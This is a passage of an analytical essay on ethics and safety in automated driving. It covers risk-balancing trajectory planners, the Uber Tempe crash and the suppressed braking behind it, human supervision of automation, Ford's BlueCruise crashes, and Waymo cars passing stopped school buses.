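The researchers tested the planner in about 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. Some reproduce recorded traffic in Europe, the United States and China, and others were designed to be dangerous. The researchers compared the planner with a "selfish" one that considered only the risk to the car and with a standard one that had no risk term.

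Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey weights and also tested each principle separately. For each planner he added up the harm in all the simulated collisions:

| Planner | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to everyone else | Of which pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
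| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one reduced harm to vulnerable people by 56% and raised harm to its own occupants by about 6%, as the researchers wanted. Harm to people in other vehicles also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23, calculated by subtracting harm to vulnerable people from harm to everyone except the occupants. Total harm fell by only 2%.

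The bottom half of the table gives less support for combining principles. The planner that minimised only total risk caused the least harm overall and protected vulnerable people almost as well as the combined planner. Maximin alone was worse for vulnerable people than the selfish planner, and nearly as bad overall as the planner that ignored risk. The simulations support including risk to other people in the cost function much more strongly than they support adding the equality and maximin terms. Differences of a few tenths may also be due to chance, since the accident data are sparse, according to the 2022 version of the paper.

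Capping the maximum acceptable risk made a larger difference. Adding a limit of 10⁻⁵ to the combined planner lowered total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a reduction about ten times the gap between the combined and selfish planners. Tightening the limit to 10⁻⁶ raised total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulation, in which other road users follow fixed paths and do not react to the car. A car that slows or stops as a precaution may be hit by a vehicle whose driver would have braked in real traffic.

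The same limitation kept him from testing the responsibility term. When nobody else can avoid a collision, the whole responsibility falls on the car.

Geisslinger also found that the planners usually chose similar paths, so an observer would hardly notice the difference between them in a single scenario. It showed only in the totals across scenarios. Regulators therefore could not detect a selfish planner by riding in the car. They would need the planner's cost function or a very large number of test results.

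The published tests all took place in simulation. In February 2023, TUM announced that it would try the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR, but the experiments in Geisslinger's dissertation, accepted in April 2024, were still simulated, with a simplified car that follows its planned path perfectly. The planner also accounts for uncertainty only about where other people will go. It assumes that the car has correctly detected everyone and located them exactly.

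### Are the principles being used properly?

Kirchmair and Paulo replied in the same journal later in 2023 with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises their two complaints: that the planner takes some of its principles out of context, and that these principles may directly oppose each other in some scenarios.

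The complaint about context applies most clearly to maximin. Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's prospects over a whole life, and he imagined people choosing it without knowing how likely they were to end up in any position. The planner applies it to two seconds of driving, and the maximin term leaves out probabilities that the planner has already estimated. This is why the cyclist ends up at greater risk in the second version of the overtaking example. A term for the greatest individual risk, instead of the greatest harm, would avoid that result and still give priority to the person in most danger.

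The Munich researchers would probably agree that their principles conflict, since their own examples show it. Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted in October 2023, partly responds to this kind of criticism. He presents the planner as a first proposal and an improvement on earlier software, not as a complete ethical theory, and he uses the survey to decide how much each principle should count.

That makes the weights less arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why a given gain in equality justifies a given increase in risk. A weighted sum always produces an answer, even when the principles conflict completely, and the car acts on it without any sign of the conflict. Still, critics can work out the levelling-down problem by hand only because the formula and weights are public.

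Poszler continued this work in her dissertation, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024), which proposes another decision model for self-driving vehicles in hazardous situations and lists value-laden terms that still need technical definitions.

### Risk from the other person's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues, based in Eindhoven and Ingolstadt, make a different criticism, which is that the Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from the information its own car has, while other road users have different information. When a car overtakes through a driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead of her, its software may calculate that there is almost certainly enough room, but the manoeuvre looks much more dangerous to her because she could not see the car coming.

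They also claim that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. That seems wrong, because the planner's harm model gives the cyclist and the car separate values. But their point about what each side can predict is new.

In their planner, the car estimates two risks for each of the other road users. The first uses the car's uncertainty about what the other person will do, and the second uses the other person's supposed uncertainty about the car. Adding up the first kind over the planned path gives an egoistic risk cost, and adding up the second gives an altruistic one. The collective risk cost is their average:

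J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

The planner minimises one of these costs together with the car's deviation from its intended path and speed.

The researchers used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 based on recordings from an American highway. They simulated each one seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two, at low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car.

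Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%, while the car's own risk cost rose by 7.5 to 8.7%. The purely altruistic planner did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk but did not consistently protect the others much better than the collective planner did. At the T-junctions, the collective planner covered about 1% less distance than the egoistic one, so reducing the risk to others slowed the car only slightly.

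The car responded sensibly to uncertainty. In one merging scenario, it sped up and took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well. When they couldn't, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back. Many careful human drivers do something similar when they aren't sure anyone has seen them.

These percentages compare scores on the planner's own cost function; they don't measure reductions in injuries. A planner that minimises the collective cost should score well on that function. The size of the trade-off is still informative, because in most of the comparisons other road users gained proportionally more than the car lost.

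Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of what other road users expect from a car are still at an early stage. They multiplied a predicted spread of the car's future positions by a factor below, equal to or above one, using the same factor for everyone in a scenario. A real car would have to estimate whether a particular driver had noticed it, perhaps from little more than that driver's position and speed.

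They also used the neural network that the Munich planner relies on to predict other people's movements. They found that it often gave physically impossible predictions and was overconfident about the first moments, so they replaced such predictions with a simpler calculation. This is a problem for the Munich results too, because an overconfident prediction makes the estimated risks wrong before the planner applies any ethical principle to them.

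As in Munich, the simulated road users did not react to the car. That limitation affects the central idea here, because a driver's surprise is dangerous mainly for what she does next, such as braking hard or swerving into another lane. The study shows that a car can take other people's uncertainty into account with little disadvantage to itself, but because the simulated drivers never reacted in these ways, it can't show how many crashes this would prevent.

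## The Uber test car in Tempe: braking held back to avoid false alarms

The Munich planner assumes that the car has correctly detected everyone around it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before it hit her, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene.

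The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB identifies probable causes and recommends changes but does not assign legal liability.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one safety driver aboard, on a road with a 45 mph limit. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software made of Herzberg:

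| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
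| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software used an object's label and earlier positions to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. Whenever Herzberg's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore lost the evidence that she was crossing, even though the sensors continued to detect her as she walked towards the car's lane.

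A stable label might not have been enough, because even when the software recognised a pedestrian, it did not consider crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. It could only infer this from the person's movement. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks and trained its safety drivers to expect it, and the drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling people not to cross. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

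At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then began what Uber called action suppression, holding back the brakes for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the driver when the suppression began.

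Uber had programmed two responses for the end of the second. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If it couldn't, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to lessen the impact. Herzberg was by then far too close for the first response, so the car sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

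### What the delay expressed

Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because of false alerts. A car that stops hard for a drifting plastic bag may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 collisions followed a needless stop.

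For one second, Uber's car would not brake hard, no matter how likely the danger was. Under the threshold rule, this would mean no death was bad enough to justify risking a needless stop, which presumably nobody at Uber believed. The delay makes sense only if someone else deals with the real dangers.

The rule can take the safety driver into account. If she fails to act in time with probability q, the expected cost of waiting falls from p × C_miss to p × q × C_miss, and the car should brake when

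p > C_false / (C_false + q × C_miss)

Suppose again that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alert. With nobody supervising, q is 1 and the threshold is 1%. With a driver who catches 99 dangers out of 100, q is 0.01 and the threshold rises to about 50%, so a good driver justifies setting the car to brake much less readily. The safety driver in Tempe spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the centre console. If that is a rough guide to how often she would have missed a danger, q is about 0.34 and the threshold drops to about 3%. Uber filmed its drivers and could have estimated q from the recordings, but it rarely looked at them.

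A short delay can also be useful because the sensors gather more evidence, which may show that the obstacle is only a bag. But a car at 43 mph covers about 19 metres in a second. The NTSB accepts that briefly holding back the brakes may be reasonable in a system under development, but objects to combining this with not braking when a crash is unavoidable. Germany later required driverless cars to reduce damage, which would forbid not braking in that situation.

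Without the one-second delay, the best-known detail of the crash, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Constant braking at 7 m/s² from there would have lowered the impact speed from 39 to about 17 mph, which most pedestrians survive. But the software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. Engineers had limited the braking to keep it smooth and avoid extreme manoeuvres, but in an emergency these limits caused much of the harm that people attribute to the delay.

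After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, and programmed the car to brake even when braking could only soften an impact. It also made the software keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alerts, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, where needless stops are less dangerous.

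### The brakes Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

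Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, repeated the scenario on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

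Uber fixed the incompatibility before it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority. Before the crash, Uber had replaced a factory safety system with software that was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions, and had left the safety driver to compensate for its shortcomings.

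### Why people supervise automation badly

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had driven this route 73 times with the software in control. According to her streaming records, a television show played on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

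She clearly broke Uber's rules, but researchers had been describing this kind of behavior for decades. They call it automation complacency, which means that people who monitor a reliable machine check it less and less carefully. The NTSB cites studies of simulated industrial monitoring and air traffic control, and its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make its supervisor less useful. A safety driver who has watched the car handle the same junction dozens of times has little reason, from experience, to expect the next trip to go differently.

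Uber used to put a second person in each car to record unusual events on a laptop. It removed that person in the autumn of 2017, after installing a tablet that made recording simpler, and told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) contrasts this with Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, which used two people. A second person could have noticed Herzberg, and would have made it awkward for the driver to watch television. The driver, now alone, also had to look away from the road to record events on the tablet.

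Uber's checks on its safety drivers were also weak. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Managers usually watched the recordings only after someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings beforehand. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

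### The nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in Vasquez's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly the plane themselves, lost control of it. Elish objects that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how the automation had shaped their task.

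The legal outcome in Tempe fits her description. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the show and had been looking at work messages on another phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. By then Uber had sold its self-driving division.

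The NTSB also named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The state did not require an application from companies that tested with a person aboard.

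Vasquez was partly to blame, and Elish's idea allows for that. She could have prevented the crash by doing the job she had agreed to do. But it was unfair that she was charged when the people who removed the second employee, disabled the factory brakes and left the recordings unwatched were not. Their decisions affected every test car on the road, while hers affected only one. Prosecutors could answer that criminal law needs a specific act by a specific person, and that it is much easier to prove that someone looked away than that a staffing decision was reckless. This explains why only Vasquez was charged, but it also gives companies a reason to keep a person in the seat even when they doubt that the person can do the job.

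### Meaningful human control

If a person in the seat is not enough for control, what would be? The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
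- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to hold the steering wheel. A driverless car could meet both, while the car in Tempe met neither very well despite having a person aboard. Everyone at Uber presumably wanted the car to avoid people wherever they crossed, but the software did not respond to that reason when someone crossed outside a crosswalk. As for tracing, the knowledge needed for responsible control was split between the engineers and Vasquez. The engineers understood the one-second delay but had little information about how attentive the drivers were. Vasquez knew that she was supposed to intervene but could not know when the delay had begun.

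Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned the tracking condition into a score for a planned path T:

S(T) = B(w) × Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(T)

Sᵢ(T) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the path serves person i's reasons, averaged over its duration. The weight wᵢ is that person's importance. B(w) is a balance factor that equals 1 when all the weights are equal and falls to 0 if any weight is zero.

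They tested the score in a simulation based on a real incident involving a Tesla. A car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a two-lane road with no oncoming traffic, where solid lines forbid overtaking. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants room and dislikes having a car behind her for long. The car can overtake, leaving her a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind her.

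With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured overtaking with the large gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option scored highest. Suryana and colleagues stress that the score is meant to show a conflict that would stay hidden if the car simply followed the rules, not to endorse breaking the law.

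It is odd that a method for respecting everyone's reasons ranks the closest pass highest. The likely reason is that its formulas, assuming they use metres and seconds, penalize waiting far more heavily than a frightening pass. Passing one metre closer than the cyclist's safe distance lowers the safety part of her score only to e^(−0.2), or 82%, and only while the car is that close. Following her for ten seconds longer than the driver's patience lasts lowers his score to e^(−2), or 14%. The earlier rulebook ranked the cyclist's room above progress, so it would have ruled out the small gap immediately.

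The balance factor gives less protection than it seems to. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and cannot change which path scores best unless it makes every score zero. The framework is more useful for inspecting a planner's choices than for making them. A regulator could use it to ask a manufacturer whose reasons a path had served, and the manufacturer would have to defend its constants in public.

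### Hands-free on the highway

People with no training as safety drivers can now buy cars that depend on human supervision. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways as long as they watch the road. On 24 February 2024 in San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed the driver of that car. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stationary car at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and two people died. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked.

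NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a trade-off similar to Uber's. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, counting a vehicle as stationary if the sensors had never registered it as moving. Ford feared that the software would mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake suddenly in fast traffic. Automatic emergency braking could still intervene, but only if the radar and camera together detected the vehicle with high confidence, which Ford did not expect at such speeds in the dark. Uber suppressed braking for a second, whereas Ford ruled out cruise-control braking for stationary vehicles whenever the car was going faster than 65 mph. The owner's manual did not mention this limit, so drivers had to brake in situations that Ford had not told them about.

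Ford watched its drivers more closely than Uber had. A camera tracked their eyes and triggered a warning after five seconds of looking away, but a brief glance at the road restarted the count. A driver who looked back for half a second after every four and a half seconds away could miss 27 of every 30 seconds of road without a warning. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, expects a warning after three seconds of looking away, or after ten seconds in total within any 30, and the count resets only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. Ford's camera also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

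As in Tempe, the NTSB named the drivers' failures as the probable causes. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The system's failure to detect the stopped car contributed to the San Antonio crash, and Ford's loose integration of speed control contributed to the one in Philadelphia. The board wants Ford to prevent drivers from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is in use, and to warn them about repeated short glances away from the road. It also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. NTSB (2026) called for common performance requirements and more oversight as well, but the board can only recommend these changes.

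### Tesla's approval in Europe

In Europe, the dispute is about whether to allow such supervision on city streets. European Union law lets one country's authority approve a new technology that existing rules do not cover, at first only for its own territory. A committee of member state representatives then votes on extending the approval to the whole Union. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels campaign group, objects to using this procedure for Tesla's supervised driving system. On 30 April, it warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" could soon permit hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. On 30 June, ETSC wrote to the Union's transport ministers, citing a crash in the United States as a sign of gaps in European oversight.

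The complaint about procedure is only partly convincing, because specialist committees approve much vehicle technology, this committee's members answer to elected governments, and a parliament would struggle to assess a braking system. Whether drivers will supervise well enough matters more. A car that notices most hazards and a driver who notices most of the rest should be safer together than either alone, provided the driver keeps looking. BlueCruise's hands-free mode is restricted to highways, where pedestrians are rare. In a city, the driver may have only the two to four seconds that Vasquez would have had, and a private owner has no second employee beside him and no manager who might review the recordings. Since July 2026, the Union has required all new cars to warn distracted drivers. A warning can make a driver look back at the road, but he still needs time to understand what he sees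 and to brake.

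## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Ford and Tesla rely on a driver who watches the road, but Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Its remote staff respond to the cars' requests for guidance but don't steer them. In autumn 2025, some of these taxis slowed or stopped for school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, then drove on while the law still required them to wait.

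An American school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, called a stop arm, on the driver's side. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them. Under Texas law, a driver who has stopped for the bus may continue only when the bus starts moving, the bus driver waves her on, or the signals turn off.

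### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across its front and drove along its entire left side. It passed the crossing control arm near children who were getting off, and then the stop arm. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible. That may explain why the car set off, but the stop arm should have come into view as it rounded the bus.

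NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a video of the incident spread online. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

The Austin school district put stop-arm cameras on all its buses in 2016, and by 20 November 2025 they had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district to Waymo, describes a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. In other videos, cars passed the bus's first stop arm and then stopped abruptly before the second.

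The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo said in a 5 November letter that it had updated its software. But Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November, three days after the last of the 19 violations, so the district could not yet tell whether the fix worked. Waymo refused to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered the update sufficient.

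### The feature behind the recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December, traces the problem to features meant to keep the company's cars from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

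Waymo had used these features for some time without this result. The trouble started with a 20 August release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

A better or worse prediction can reverse a car's priorities, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 100 to blocking a priority vehicle, a figure its designers chose with fire engines in mind, and a penalty of 40 to passing a stop arm when nobody is in the way. If the software estimates a 10% chance that the car is blocking the bus, the expected penalty is 10 for waiting and 40 for driving on, so the car waits. If an update raises that estimate to 60%, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 60 and the car drives on, although nobody has changed the original penalties.

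Waymo does not explain in its recall report how its software weighed the two considerations. But the remedy amounts to a ranked rule like those in a rulebook, with staying stopped for a bus with active signals now placed above getting out of anyone's way. Under that ranking, the car should stay stopped even if its software wrongly concludes that the car is blocking the bus.

Waymo's engineers had sensibly decided that its cars should not obstruct buses. Presumably nobody decided that this aim should override the duty to protect the children getting off them. Reviewers would probably have approved the feature on its own, and might also have approved the new prediction method on its own, because the problem arose only when the two worked together.

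Waymo first noticed the behaviour on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went on. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the behaviour. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations, so at least seven were not among those citations, and some may have had another cause.

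### A wrong answer from Michigan

One such cause came to light in January. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin when a westbound bus stopped to pick up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the scene from video. The road had no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The Waymo car stopped first, and three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

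The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

In Austin, the software had stopped the car correctly and the agent's mistake set it moving again, whereas in Tempe, Uber had relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined why the agent answered that way.

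Suppose the car's software is 95% sure that the bus's signals are active, but an agent who answers such questions correctly 98% of the time says "No". The software's estimate puts the odds that the signals are active at 19 to 1. An agent is 49 times as likely to say "No" when the signals are off (98%) as when they are on (2%), so the answer lowers the odds to 19 to 49, a probability of about 28%. If wrongly passing the bus is 99 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when that probability is below 1%, so it should stay where it is.

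A second "No" from another agent would lower the probability to 0.8%, just low enough for the car to go. This assumes the agents make their mistakes independently, but two people looking at the same unclear video might make the same mistake. Waymo could reasonably require a second opinion for "No" and accept a single "Yes", because a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait briefly. Germany goes further by requiring a driverless car to refuse a remote instruction that its software recognises as dangerous.

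In December, NHTSA had already told Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. Since the Austin incident, a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote operators, according to School Bus Fleet.

### Violations after the fix

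The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, five more than in its November letter, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB later added another violation, from 25 March, to its investigation.

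On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem, and announced it on 9 November. The agency found that more than half of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had updated every affected car. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report, gives the number of vehicles under review as 2,895.

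This is strong evidence that the November update was not enough. It doesn't prove that the priority-vehicle defect remained, because NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. No one has shown that the wrong answer from Michigan, for example, had anything to do with that feature, and Waymo's recall report does not mention remote assistance. People were also watching Waymo's cars more closely by then, so they may have reported a larger share of the violations.

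Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, especially if it holds in Austin, where every bus has a camera. But schools close for much of the summer, and violations can go uncited, as happened with the first incident Waymo connected with the defect.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. When Austin's school district reported its 19 Waymo cases, it had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August 2025, so Waymo accounted for less than 0.3% of the total. A fair comparison with human drivers also requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. NHTSA asked for Waymo's count in the December letter.

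### When may a car break a traffic rule?

Gerdes and Thornton wanted breaking a traffic law to count as a penalty in the planner's formula, so that a car could cross a lane line to get past an obstacle. Their argument is strongest when the car can check for the danger the rule is meant to prevent. A lane line keeps cars away from oncoming traffic, so crossing it endangers nobody if the car can see a long stretch of empty road.

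Drivers have to wait for a stopped school bus because they can't reliably tell whether a child is hidden in front of it or about to run back for something she has dropped. Waymo told KXAN, the Austin television station behind NewsNation's report, that its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. In its recall report, Waymo adds that the sensors remained fully able to detect people while the cars drove past. Both defences rely on judging case by case whether it is safe to pass, which the law deliberately doesn't let drivers do.

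The waiting car can still have good reasons to move. Staying still could kill someone if a truck is about to hit the car from behind or an ambulance cannot get through. The car should first look for a way out that doesn't pass the bus, such as pulling to the side. A bus that has broken down with its stop arm out is an easier case, because its driver can wave traffic on and the law then allows the car to go.

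But the car has to recognize when a bus driver is waving it on. Austin police told KXAN that Waymo cars had ignored officers' directions when the traffic light was green, and Waymo said it was making progress with gestures. Until the software can read gestures reliably, a remote agent may have to, and it is better to ask the agent whether the bus driver is waving the car on than whether the bus's signals are active.

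Gerdes and Thornton's method could accommodate this if engineers treated some traffic rules as stricter than others. They could let the car weigh crossing a lane line against delay, but let it pass an active stop arm only to avoid a serious danger.

### The child in Santa Monica

A car can also drive too fast without breaking the law. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one and hurried across the road through the gap in front of it, and the Waymo car hit her with its front right corner. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that she fell, walked to the kerb and had minor injuries.

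Waymo stressed how suddenly she had appeared, according to School Bus Fleet. The company said the car braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her, and that in its model an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph and the braking but gives no impact speed. If Waymo's figures are right, the difference matters because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6.

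But the model holds the approach speed fixed, so it compares only how the car and the human react. It doesn't address whether the car should have been going 17 mph. The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which takes 1.6 seconds to cover at 17 mph.

The effect of a lower speed is easy to estimate. When a car brakes evenly, its impact speed v follows from its initial speed v₀, its deceleration a and its braking distance d:

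v² = v₀² − 2ad

If the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph with deceleration a over distance d, then 2ad = 17² − 6² = 253. For a car starting at 15 mph, v₀² is only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached the child. This is a rough estimate, because a slower car would have arrived slightly later, when the child would have been somewhere else. It still suggests that the car might not have hit her if it had been going 2 mph slower.

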